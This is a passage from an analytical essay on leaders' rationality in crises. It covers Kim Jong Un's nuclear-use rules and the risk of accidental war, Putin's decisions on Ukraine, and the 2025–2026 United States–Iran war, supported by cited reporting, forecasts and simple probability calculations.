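Better evidence comes from the occasions when Kim could have gone further and did not, as with Guam, and from his pursuit of the same goal through threats, summits and new alliances. But Lamson, Bidgood and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Empathy*, warn analysts not to assume that an adversary will act as he has in the past. Two members of their team, Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker, argued in January 2024 that Kim had made a strategic decision to go to war, as his grandfather had. Nearly three years later he has not attacked South Korea, which counts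 against the forecast, though Carlin and Hecker gave no date.

### How a rational ruler could start a nuclear war

Kim could want to live, reason well and still start a nuclear war. South Korea plans to strike North Korea's leadership and, under a concept called "Kill Chain", to destroy its missile launchers before they can fire. These plans are meant to deter Kim, but they also give him a reason to fire early, before he loses the ability to fire. The 2022 law permits a nuclear strike if North Korea detects an imminent attack on its leaders, even one without nuclear weapons, according to SBS News' *'Threat to peace, security'*.

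Suppose Kim suspects an attack is coming, and he values keeping power at 100 and losing everything at 0. If he waits, he loses everything if the attack is real and keeps power if it isn't. If he fires first, he starts a terrible war either way but might save something, an outcome he values at 10. When the chance of a real attack is *w*, waiting is worth 100(1 − *w*), so he fires only if *w* is above 0.9.

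Suppose a North Korean leader's radar operators would report 99 percent of real attacks but would also raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there was no attack. In a calm month, when the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, an alarm raises that chance to only about 9 percent, and he waits. If he puts the chance at 30 percent during a crisis, the same alarm raises it to about 98 percent, and he fires. About one in fifty of these crisis alarms would be false, and he would then have started a war that nobody wanted even though he reasoned correctly from the information he had.

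In 2017, Joseph DeTrani, a former American envoy for talks with North Korea, described another way a conflict could start. "We could stumble into something," he said. The United States might mistake a test missile for an attack and shoot it down, and North Korea might respond.

Orders given in advance also create a risk of mistaken retaliation. The 2022 law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if an attack endangers his command, a strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan "decided in advance" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). This is a sensible way to deter assassination, because killing Kim would no longer prevent retaliation. But somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. If an accident or a cyberattack cut communications during a crisis, an officer might conclude that Kim was dead and carry out the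 plan.

Article 89 of the 2026 constitution says that Kim may delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear command. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats this power as new, and suggests that it may be meant for forces that lose contact with Kim after scattering to survive an attack. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the article probably just makes older war plans public. The 2022 law supports the second reading, because its order to fire automatically already leaves the final judgement to subordinates.

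The Babel news report *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* calls the constitutional change a likely response to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. The automatic-strike rule dates from 2022, so those events cannot explain its origin, but they probably strengthened Kim's reasons for keeping it.

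The danger of accidental war requires different policies from the danger of a madman. Kim apparently wants very much to live, so threats against him can deter him in quiet times, but in a crisis they make him more likely to believe a false alarm. A direct telephone line, advance notice of exercises and a credible promise not to strike first would lower his estimate of *w*. North Korea stopped answering the South's regular calls in April 2023.

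## Putin and the invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, sent his army into Ukraine on 24 February 2022 to overthrow its government. The attack on Kyiv, the capital, failed within weeks, and the war has lasted almost five years. France, Germany and Ukraine itself had not expected a full-scale invasion, largely because they thought Putin was too sensible to try something so likely to fail. Sherman Kent's office had reasoned much the same way about Khrushchev in 1962. Others decided that Putin was no longer sensible. On the eve of the invasion Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, suggested that he might be an "irrational actor".

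### The same troops, two forecasts

The Guardian interviewed more than 100 officials and other insiders about the months before the invasion for an account the Taipei Times reprinted in February 2026. In autumn 2021, American and British intelligence agencies saw Russian troops gathering near Ukraine for the second time that year. By January they had learned much of the plan. Russia planned to land airborne troops at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, assassinate President Volodymyr Zelensky, and intern or execute Ukrainians on a prepared list.

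The French, German and Ukrainian governments thought the build-up was a bluff to put pressure on Ukraine. The French ambassador in Kyiv recalled that his government had the same information about the troops and disagreed only about "what was in Putin's head". A British defence intelligence official said the Europeans had started by asking "Why would he?" and the British by asking "Why wouldn't he?"

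An analyst's initial estimate can matter more than the evidence. If a build-up like Russia's is five times as likely before an invasion as before a bluff, an analyst who began with a 50 percent chance of invasion should raise it to about 83 percent. One who began with 5 percent should raise it only to about 21 percent, and could still reasonably call an invasion unlikely.

The sceptics had reasons to think initially that an invasion was unlikely. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight, while the rest would support a takeover or put up with it. The Europeans noticed that even 10 percent meant 4 million people, far more than the assembled force could control. Polish intelligence saw that the troops in Belarus, who would have to march on Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short of fuel, ammunition and training. Many officials also remembered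 the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and the Americans often withheld the sources of their new information.

Zelensky also resisted the warnings because he feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that this was Putin's real plan. In February his border guards intercepted a report from a Chechen commander in Belarus that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky heard the recording and was still not convinced. A senior official remembered that many people at the security council meetings were uneasy but thought it safest to agree with the president. Zelensky's disbelief looks partly motivated by these fears, though one Ukrainian general thinks it may have saved the country, because millions would have fled if he had warned of an invasion.

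European intelligence services correctly judged that Russia's plan to install a puppet government in Kyiv was unrealistic, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew what they knew. One of their officials later said they had thought the idea was "completely insane", and that they had been right. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Polish foreign intelligence, had expected Russia's own agencies to tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his soldiers.

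### What the public forecasters said

Outside experts made the same mistake. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) surveys forecasts that academics and think-tank analysts published, mostly in English, between late 2021 and the invasion. Most of these experts thought a full-scale invasion was unlikely, many of them because it would do Russia enormous harm. A report for the Institute for the Study of War listed the risks Putin would face and concluded that he was "very unlikely" to invade. Another analyst wrote that the Russian government had made "a careful cost-benefit analysis" of its uses of force and knew it could not sustain a large war.

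The experts who thought Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine correctly predicted the consequences of an invasion. In November 2021, Ivan Timofeev, who runs a foreign-policy institute in Moscow, listed seven, including a long war, Western arms for Ukraine, severe sanctions and a Ukrainian society united against Russia. He thought an invasion unlikely because he foresaw these consequences. The following March, he wrote in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022) that all seven had come true in some form. His article also shows that a realistic estimate was available to the Kremlin before the invasion.

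Driedger and Polianskii think the forecasters overlooked risk acceptance and misplaced certainty, either of which can lead a government to attack when forecasters expect it not to. Driedger's research suggests that the Russian government had accepted more risk with each attack since the mid-2000s, from Georgia in 2008 to Crimea in 2014 and then the whole of Ukraine. Misplaced certainty means believing that outcomes are more predictable, and risks smaller, than they are.

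Putin's preparations suggest that misplaced certainty mattered more than willingness to take a risk. A leader who knows his plan is unlikely to succeed should prepare for failure. But Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, which froze them as soon as the war began, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said nobody could have predicted such sanctions. The army left Ukraine's power and telephone networks intact because it expected to be running the country within days. On the day of the invasion Putin told Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, that the war would "be over in a few weeks". Two days later a Russian state news agency accidentally published an article announcing victory.

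Before the invasion there was little evidence of either factor. Well-known research described Russia's rulers as corrupt men protecting their wealth, and as cautious users of deniable force who cared above all about staying in power. Both descriptions suggested that they would show restraint. Driedger and Polianskii, who had themselves thought an invasion unlikely, find that the better forecasts considered several causes, stated their assumptions and admitted uncertainty. But admitting uncertainty always looks good after a surprise. If Putin had sent his troops home, forecasters who had confidently ruled out an invasion would have looked better than those who had admitted uncertainty.

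Their survey also leaves out most experts who wrote in other languages. *Caught off guard?* (Michaels, 2024) studied researchers in German think tanks and universities and found a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings. German officials told Michaels they had believed the high costs of an invasion would deter Moscow, and several experts said the government had shown little interest in discussing the possibility.

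Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked American scholars of international relations whether Russia would use new military force against Ukraine in the next year. Of the 378 who answered between mid-December and the end of January, 56 percent said yes, 20 percent said no and 24 percent did not know. Specialists on the region did only slightly better, with 36 of 60 saying yes, according to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*. As the blog points out, a yes also covered a small operation in the east, so fewer scholars must have expected a march on Kyiv. Scholars had done worse in February 2014, when only 14 percent of 905 expected Russian forces to intervene in Ukraine, days before those forces seized Crimea (discussed in Good Authority).

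The forecasting website Metaculus asked volunteers for the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Its *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecasts, which we can score by squaring the difference between each forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

| Date | Chance of invasion | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
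| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

An expert who put the chance at 10 percent throughout would have scored 0.81. One event cannot prove that the volunteers were better judges, and Metaculus had an incentive to publicise a success. But the volunteers were right to raise their estimate steadily as troops and intelligence reports accumulated.

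### What Putin wanted

Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that the invasion passes their test of credible theory and real deliberation. In their extract in UnHerd, they say Putin was following ordinary balance-of-power logic. He thought the West was turning Ukraine into a bulwark on Russia's border, and he called this a threat to "the very existence of our state". In December 2021 Russia proposed that Ukraine become neutral and that NATO withdraw its forces to their 1997 positions, and the United States refused. They also quote a 2008 memorandum by William Burns, then American ambassador in Moscow. Burns wrote that everyone he had spoken to in the Russian elite, including Putin's liberal critics, saw Ukrainian membership of NATO as a direct challenge.

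Gluck objects that Mearsheimer and Rosato leave out Putin's publicly stated hostility to Ukraine's separate identity. In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. They cite this essay for his assurance that Ukraine's citizens would decide its future, but the assurance is hard to reconcile with the plans to kill Ukraine's elected president and choose a replacement.

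Russia's preparations are better evidence than either the speech or the essay because Putin did not mean outsiders to see them. Greg Miller and Catherine Belton described some of them in a Washington Post investigation, *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (2022). From 2019 the FSB, Russia's security service, expanded its Ukraine unit from 30 officers to as many as 160. Ukrainian officials say it had at least two pro-Russian governments ready to take power. Just before the invasion, its officers told informants in Kyiv to leave the city but leave their keys behind, so that arriving Russians could live in their homes.

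Putin does well on the first of the four questions. He clearly wanted to control Ukraine. We cannot tell from the preparations whether he wanted this because he feared NATO, because he thought Ukraine belonged to Russia, or both, but neither motive would make him irrational. President Biden and H. R. McMaster both called him irrational for wanting to restore a lost empire, which is a judgement about his goal, not his reasoning. According to Marten's essay for PONARS Eurasia, Putin had wanted for a very long time to stay in power and to be remembered as the man who made Russia great again.

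### Five beliefs that turned out to be false

Soon after the attack failed, the military analyst Mark Cancian defended Putin's reasoning in an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* (2022) lists five assumptions behind the invasion. All proved wrong, but Cancian thinks each was based on solid data.

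| Assumption | Data behind it |
|---|---|
| Ukraine was too divided to resist effectively | 67 percent thought the country was heading in the wrong direction, and 40 percent said they would not defend it |
| Zelensky was a weak leader | He was a former comedian with no previous political experience and an approval rating of about 31 percent |
| Russia's army was highly effective | It had reformed after 2008 and succeeded in Crimea and Syria |
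| Ukraine's army was weak | It had done badly in 2014 and relied on conscripts and old Soviet equipment |
| Western military aid would be slow and limited | American training programmes had failed in Syria and Afghanistan |

Cancian's defence is strongest on the relative strength of the two armies. Putin expected to take Kyiv quickly, and it would be unfair to call that absurd when the best-informed foreign governments, in Washington and London, expected the same. Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, recalled expecting the city to fall within "a couple of weeks". When Ukraine's defence minister asked the Pentagon for better weapons, he came away feeling like a neighbour with a terminal illness who gets pity but no expensive medicine. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS study, O'Brien finds that Western experts grossly overestimated Russian forces and were far too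 confident in their judgments.

The CIA's agreement with Putin is weaker evidence for his judgement than it looks, because the agency had relied heavily on Russia's own estimates of its forces and so had largely repeated his error. An American intelligence official regretted not having a Russian general on the payroll to admit that he had never written an honest report in his career. Unlike the CIA, Putin could also have ordered an honest inspection of the Russian army.

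British and American officials did not share Putin's other belief, that Ukrainians would accept the occupation. They expected to spend the years after a Russian victory helping Ukrainian partisans. To succeed, Putin needed to take Kyiv and then hold Ukraine. If he put the chance of each at 0.9, he would have put his chance of doing both at 0.81. An American who agreed about Kyiv but put the chance of a quiet occupation at 0.2 would have estimated 0.18.

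Russia had its own evidence about what Ukrainians would do. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, saw surveys that the FSB had commissioned in February 2022. Their report, *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, gives the same figure as Cancian: 40 percent would not defend Ukraine. Of those who would not fight, about half planned to "adapt and survive", and most lived in the south and east. Only 27 percent of respondents trusted the presidency, but 68 percent trusted the army, and 51 percent thought it could repel an invasion. Zelensky was unpopular, yet many people still preferred him to the alternatives.

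Other polls gave the Kremlin less reason for confidence. Miller and Belton describe two by a firm with links to the FSB. In April 2021, 84 percent of Ukrainians said they would regard a further Russian advance as an occupation, and 2 percent as a liberation. In late January 2022, 48 percent said they were ready to defend the country. People who tell a pollster they will fight may not, so a careful analyst would have lowered that figure. But Moscow's estimate of 10 percent implied that nearly four in five of them would not fight.

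The polls also dated from peacetime. The RUSI analysts, writing as the invasion began, warned that air attacks usually make people angrier and more willing to resist. Cancian anticipates this objection, arguing that invaded countries do not always unite and that hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens worked for the German invaders after 1941. That is a good reason to expect some collaboration but not to plan for almost no resistance, especially as the Germans needed an enormous army and still faced partisans.

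Putin had better grounds for expecting a weak Western response, and his mistake here was an ordinary miscalculation about an opponent's resolve. Sanctions after 2014 had cost Russia an estimated 2.5 to 3 percent of its output each year, but they largely spared oil and gas. Work on a new gas pipeline to Germany began only a year after he took Crimea, and German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel it in the winter of 2021–22. Burns phoned Putin in November 2021 to warn him of disastrous consequences, but Putin had heard stern warnings before. Burns and Haines later said he had counted on high winter energy prices and political change in France and Germany to prevent a strong European response.

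Putin's belief about Ukrainians was motivated. The whole plan depended on it, it matched what he had written about their history, and his own intelligence services had evidence against it.

### Who could have corrected him

Mearsheimer and Rosato accept that Putin made the final decision with only a handful of like-minded advisers, but think this is normal in a crisis. Their main evidence that he consulted people is Lavrov's statement that Russia's decision-making mechanism had been "fully employed". But according to two Russian sources in the Guardian's account, Putin kept Lavrov in the dark, along with Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov and Dmitry Kozak, who handled negotiations over eastern Ukraine. If the sources are right, Lavrov did not attend the discussions he was vouching for.

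Three days before the invasion, Putin gathered his security council, sat a long way from its members and called them up one at a time to support him. The official question was whether to recognise two breakaway regions. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered through his answer, and Putin chuckled at him on national television. A Russian insider said Naryshkin had information about Ukraine that did not match what the others were saying. Putin asked on camera for other views, and nobody spoke. Off camera, Kozak told him that an invasion would be a disaster and went on arguing with him alone after the meeting.

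This was closer to Keren Yarhi-Milo's "ritual" than to open debate. But Putin was not completely cut off from other views. Kozak objected to his face. According to RUSI researchers cited in the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, Naryshkin had asked Putin to delay the invasion because his service needed more time, and Putin refused. A British minister quoted by Gluck thought the problem was partly that people didn't tell Putin what he needed to hear and partly that he didn't listen when they did.

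Miller and Belton could not establish how much of the polling reached Putin, though officials told them that the FSB kept sending up cheerful reports. A later RUSI study found that Russian spies routinely exaggerated their successes and hid their weaknesses from superiors, according to The Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023). Russian officers had promised that their agents in Ukraine would help the invaders. Some agents sabotaged Ukrainian defences, but others seem to have kept the money and done nothing. Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician close to Putin, also assured Moscow that Zelensky's government would collapse.

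Putin had a respectable reason for consulting so few people, since a wider debate might have leaked. But this secrecy excluded the critics who knew Ukraine best, and American intelligence discovered the plan anyway. Like Saddam, Putin received bad information partly because he had made people afraid of him.

Given what Putin believed, the invasion served his wish to control Ukraine. If nine in ten Ukrainians would not fight and Europe would protest only briefly, a few weeks of war would have secured his place in history with modest losses. The invasion was less suited to the goal Mearsheimer and Rosato attribute to him, which is protecting Russia from NATO. Timofeev argued that even control of Ukraine would do little for Russia's security, because NATO would build up its forces along the rest of the border. A leader worried mainly about NATO should have expected that response even if Kyiv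 fell in three days.

### Retreat, mobilisation and nuclear threats

Putin changed his methods when the first plan failed. Russia seized about 115,000 square kilometres in less than five weeks, according to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a 2026 study by Seth Jones and Riley McCabe. Putin then withdrew his army from around Kyiv and concentrated on the east and south. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* describes him as trying to annex territory there in practice, even though most of his first objectives had failed. In September 2022 he called up reservists, an unpopular step he had avoided for seven months, and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. By November Ukraine had recovered some 75,000 square kilometres.

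Putin was much slower to replace the people who had misled him. Six months into the invasion, American officials had seen no sign that he had punished any of his spy chiefs, and they believed that the head of the FSB's Ukraine operations still had his job. Medvedchuk did lose favour. A ruler who wanted better intelligence would probably have started with the FSB, whose forecasts had failed badly, unless he suspected that it had told him what he wanted to hear.

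Putin and his officials have repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons. He has not used them, even though Ukraine has retaken land he had declared Russian forever and has attacked his fleet at Sevastopol. Good Authority reports that some scholars, including Caitlin Talmadge, saw the call-up of reservists as a sign that he did not want to use strategic nuclear weapons, at least in the short term, because he had chosen a slow and costly way of avoiding defeat over a quick and possibly suicidal one.

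Marten had predicted this restraint in March 2022. She expected Putin not to attack NATO or use nuclear weapons deliberately, and thought his threats might be a bluff of the kind Nixon had tried. Her reason helps explain how Putin could misjudge Ukraine so badly and still be open to deterrence. He needed accurate, recent reports to predict how Ukrainians would react, but he had already learned what a nuclear war would do to Russia as a young KGB officer in the 1970s. She thought miscalculation was the greater danger, partly because he liked taking risks and had boasted of it in his autobiography.

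Her forecast has held for nearly five years. That does not prove Putin would show the same restraint if his army collapsed or he was about to lose Crimea, since neither has happened.

### Why he has not stopped

The war has gone badly for Russia in 2026. Jones and McCabe estimate that between February 2022 and June 2026 it suffered 1.4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 450,000 dead. Each month it was losing at least 30,000 soldiers (dead, wounded or missing) and recruiting about 27,000. In April and May it lost about 400 square kilometres more than it captured. Its troops were more than 20 kilometres from the city of Sloviansk and advancing about 90 metres a day. At that rate they would take over seven months to reach it, and Russia would lose about 220,000 more soldiers along the whole front in that time.

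Putin has nonetheless shown little interest in a settlement. Russian, American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed to a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). A week later The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that American and European intelligence expected Putin to fight at least through the winter. On 7 December Peskov said no more talks were planned that year, though he thought it too early to call the process stalled.

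One possible reason is that Putin's goals have changed. Mearsheimer and Rosato think his aims grew during the war, as often happens, from keeping Ukraine out of the Western camp to taking its land. Jones and McCabe think he still wants to subjugate Ukraine, as he did in 2022, by annexing it or installing an ally in Kyiv, and has changed only his methods. In either case, he may value Ukraine so highly that he accepts losses others would consider ruinous. His conduct fits this explanation, but so would almost any persistence, so the explanation needs other evidence, some of which his 2021 essay provides.

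Putin may also be fighting on merely to justify the deaths of Russian soldiers. That would be bad reasoning, because those soldiers are lost whatever he does next. But this motive is hard to distinguish from fear for his own position, since the same deaths would make a poor settlement difficult to explain to Russians.

Fear could make it sensible for him to continue even with little hope of winning. Score victory at 100, keeping power after a compromise at 70, and overthrow at 0. If a compromise carries a 30 percent risk of overthrow, it is worth 49. Another year of war might carry a 5 percent risk of overthrow and a 10 percent chance of victory, with the same compromise still available at the end. Fighting is then worth

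0.95 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 49) ≈ 51,

so he fights, and unless something changes he will make the same choice the next year. If the compromise were perfectly safe for him, it would be worth 70 and fighting only about 69, so he would stop. His soldiers' lives do not appear anywhere in the sum.

These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence that Putin expects to fall if he makes peace. Marten's description of his power makes the idea somewhat plausible: he keeps his allies by protecting and rewarding them, and would lose his own protection if he could no longer do so. The government's internet restrictions and crackdown on free speech suggest that it worries about public opinion, but governments at war often take such measures.

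Bad information is the explanation that best fits Putin's record. In late August, CIA director John Ratcliffe visited Moscow and urged Russia's leaders to make a deal soon because their military and economic position was getting worse. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* cites a single anonymous source, who said Putin had set aside time to see Ratcliffe but dropped the meeting after hearing his message. The source complained that Ratcliffe had talked as though Zelensky were already within sight of the Kremlin.

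If the story is true, the bad news did reach Putin and he did not want to discuss it. But Ratcliffe represented a government that wanted the war to end, so Putin had some reason to suspect him of exaggerating. Putin must also know about at least some of his difficulties, since in May he greatly reduced his annual military parade because of the threat from Ukrainian long-range weapons.

Putin may know about Russia's losses and still believe that Ukraine will give way first. Ukraine is short of interceptor missiles, and American stocks have dwindled during the war with Iran. Officials in Washington worried that the Kremlin would see this as an opportunity. If Putin believes that time favours Russia, he could be wrong without being foolish, and he would have a reason to wait out the winter.

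Костенко (2026) reports in *Путін навряд чи піде на переговори раніше весни 2027 року* that Ratcliffe expects Ukraine to hold its positions through the winter and Putin to avoid negotiations until at least the spring of 2027. If Putin is waiting for Ukraine to weaken and it does not, he can be expected to lower his demands. If he instead fears what peace would do to him at home, a bad winter at the front will not be enough to make him settle.

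## The United States and Iran, 2025–2026: both sides called irrational

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Fox News reported that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, defended the attack by saying that "religious fanatic lunatics" ran Iran. President Trump's critics soon made similar claims about him. The war continues and both governments keep their records closed, so analysts know less about these decisions than about Khrushchev's or Saddam's.

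### From the June 2025 strikes to the December stalemate

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's military and nuclear sites, and the United States then struck three of the nuclear sites. Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. Early in 2026 Trump sent the largest American force to the region since 2003 and demanded a new nuclear agreement. Negotiators met in Geneva less than 48 hours before the 2026 attack, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026).

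| 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack. Iran fires on Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocks the Strait of Hormuz |
| 8 April | The United States and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire, days after Trump threatened to end Iran's civilisation |
| Mid-April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iran's ports |
| 18 May | Trump puts off new strikes |
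| 17 June | The two governments sign a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after Iran attacks merchant ships |
| Late July | Trump again holds back from a larger attack |

Tankers carry much of the world's oil and gas through the strait. In early December the talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was again blockading Iran's ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait.

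### The claim that Iran's rulers want martyrdom

People who think Iran cannot be deterred usually point to its rulers' religion. In 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis argued that mutual assured destruction would attract rather than restrain leaders who expected the end of the world. He suggested watching 22 August of that year, a date with religious significance, but it passed quietly. Rubio made a similar argument in 2026, saying that "pure theology" drove Iran's decisions (JNS, *Rubio on Iran*) and that clerics with "an apocalyptic vision of the future" must never have nuclear weapons (MEAWW, *Marco Rubio says US strikes on Iran were ‘last best chance’*).

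American intelligence agencies had taken a different view in a November 2007 estimate. They judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international pressure, and inferred that a "cost-benefit approach" guided its decisions. In February 2012 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN in an exchange reproduced by Maclean's that he and his colleagues considered the Iranian regime "a rational actor".

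After members of Congress objected, Dempsey clarified his remark, saying that the regime's conduct since the 1979 revolution had shown "an evident pattern" of trying above all to stay in power. He added that its leaders might still be unreasonable and could badly misjudge American will, according to Defence IQ's *Iran could make gross misjudgment, Chairman says* (2012). Singh (2012) wrote in *Is the Iranian Regime Rational?* that a rational government need not see the world as Americans do or make the choices they would make.

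Iran's earlier war with Iraq gives some support both to those who call its leaders irrational and to those who call them rational. Iranian commanders sent young volunteers across minefields with promises of paradise. But in 1988, when the war was going badly, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire that he compared to drinking poison. Both decisions may have come from a strong desire to preserve the state.

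It is unclear why Khamenei was meeting senior officials above ground in daylight when he was killed, with a huge American force nearby. He was 86 and may not have minded dying as a martyr. He may also have thought an attack unlikely so soon after a round of talks. Even if he was ready to die, that does not mean he was ready to lose the Islamic Republic, which chose his son Mojtaba to replace him.

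Rubio also made an argument for war that a government could accept while agreeing with Dempsey that Iran's rulers were rational. He said Iran was weaker than it had ever been and was building a shield of missiles and drones that would soon protect its nuclear sites. This argument is close to Fearon's account of preventive war.

### What Iran did when attacked

Iran responded mildly in June 2025, but in 2026 it attacked its neighbours and closed the strait. A ruler who consistently wants to survive could do both. The regime might, for example, value its survival at 100 points and expect to lose 30 by closing the strait, through lost exports, angry neighbours and heavier bombing. In 2025 it might have put its risk of overthrow at 5 percent with the strait open and 2 percent with it closed, so closing it would have gained only 3 points. In 2026, with its leader dead and its enemies talking of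 a new government, it might have put those risks at 50 and 15 percent. Closing the strait would then have gained 35 points, more than the 30 lost.

On this reading, Washington could learn very little from Iran's mild response in 2025 about what Iran would do in a war for its existence. Suppose an American official thought Iran's rulers were equally likely to be timid or to be weighing the consequences. If timid rulers had a 95 percent chance of responding mildly in June 2025, and rulers who weighed the consequences had a 90 percent chance, the mild response should have raised the official's estimate of the chance that they were timid from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

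Israel had made a similar misjudgement in April 2024. Its officials told the New York Times that they had not expected a strong reaction when Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Damascus and killed several generals. Iran answered with a large missile and drone attack on Israel. David Cameron, then the British foreign secretary, said the attack showed Iran's "true nature". When an interviewer asked what Britain would do if someone flattened its consulate, he conceded that it would take very strong action. In *The Kay Burley Path to World Peace*, Wright (2024) uses the exchange to illustrate attribution error. He suspects the Israeli officials may have been lying about their surprise.

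Iran's retaliation in 2026 brought it some protection. Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026) reports that Trump put off new strikes in May partly because Gulf leaders feared Iranian attacks on their oil facilities and urged him to give negotiations another chance. If Iran's rulers had hoped to make their neighbours restrain Washington, they partly succeeded.

Iran's rulers also chose to stop short of destruction, which leaders who wanted an apocalypse would not have done. In April they rejected a 45-day truce and proposed their own terms, then accepted a two-week ceasefire. They later signed the June memorandum.

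Washington had expected Iran to give in before the war began. On 22 February Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said the president was "curious" why Iran had not "capitulated", according to RFE/RL's *Witkoff Says Trump 'Curious' Why Iran Hasn't 'Capitulated'*. In Dartmouth's *Iran and the chimera of capitulation* (2026), a critic answered that Witkoff and Trump expected the weaker party to give in, as it might in a property deal, and did not account for ideology and national pride.

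Threats may affect Iran even though it refused to give in. Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from "compellence", which aims to make an opponent do something. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to give way in public and trust the other side to stop there. Iran had reason to doubt that because it was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement when Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Israel attacked in June 2025 while American and Iranian negotiators were still in talks. *Toothless and Faithless* (Yi, 2026) explains Iran's resistance with the theory that Reid Pauly applied to Saddam.

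The same distrust may help explain why Iran refused an offer that American negotiators treated as a test. They proposed to give Iran free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme, reasoning that a government interested only in electricity would accept. Iran called the offer an assault on its dignity. It may have wanted to keep the option of a bomb, but a government interested only in electricity might also refuse to depend on fuel from a country that had broken the last agreement.

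Some of Iran's choices are hard to defend even as means of survival. Its attacks on the Gulf states brought Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain into the war against it. In July its attacks on merchant ships wrecked an agreement that had just lifted the American blockade, and Trump responded with more strikes and another blockade. Iran's leaders may have thought that control of the strait was their only lasting protection, or they may have overestimated how much the United States would tolerate, the kind of mistake Dempsey had warned about. On present evidence, Iran's rulers consider the consequences of their actions but sometimes misjudge them, and a wish to die is not needed to explain anything they did in 2025 or 2026.

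### What Trump was told

*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, reconstructs Trump's decision from interviews with anonymous sources. On 11 February, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Trump in the White House that Iran would be too weak to close the strait and that bombing might help Iranians overthrow their government. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

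American intelligence officers spent the night checking the Israeli plan, which they divided into four aims. They thought the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's armed forces. They judged the other two aims, a popular uprising and a new secular government, "detached from reality". The next day John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical". Trump said regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the first two aims. He seems to have accepted the assessment on this point, since his decision no longer depended on the aims his analysts had ruled out.

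Trump was less willing to accept warnings about the war itself. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that a major campaign would badly deplete American weapons and that securing the strait would be enormously difficult. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew that things would be all right, Trump answered, "Because it always is." He assumed that Iran would capitulate before it closed the strait. He had been encouraged by Iran's mild response in June and by the January raid that captured Venezuela's president without any American deaths.

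If this account is accurate, Trump's belief in a quick war was motivated reasoning. He had a specific warning from his senior military adviser but relied instead on a run of successes in much easier operations. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) also reports that officials warned him Iran could close the strait, attack American forces and survive an attempt at regime change.

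The advisers who talked to reporters had a motive to exaggerate their doubts, because the war was unpopular by April. American preparations provide an independent check on their accounts. In RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the analysts Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill point out that a government expecting wide retaliation would probably have put more air defences in the Gulf states beforehand, and that one expecting trouble in the strait might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before Iran's conventional warships. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the administration had planned for a closure of the strait. Lomas and Savill accept that the administration had considered the risk, but think its leaders then played it down.

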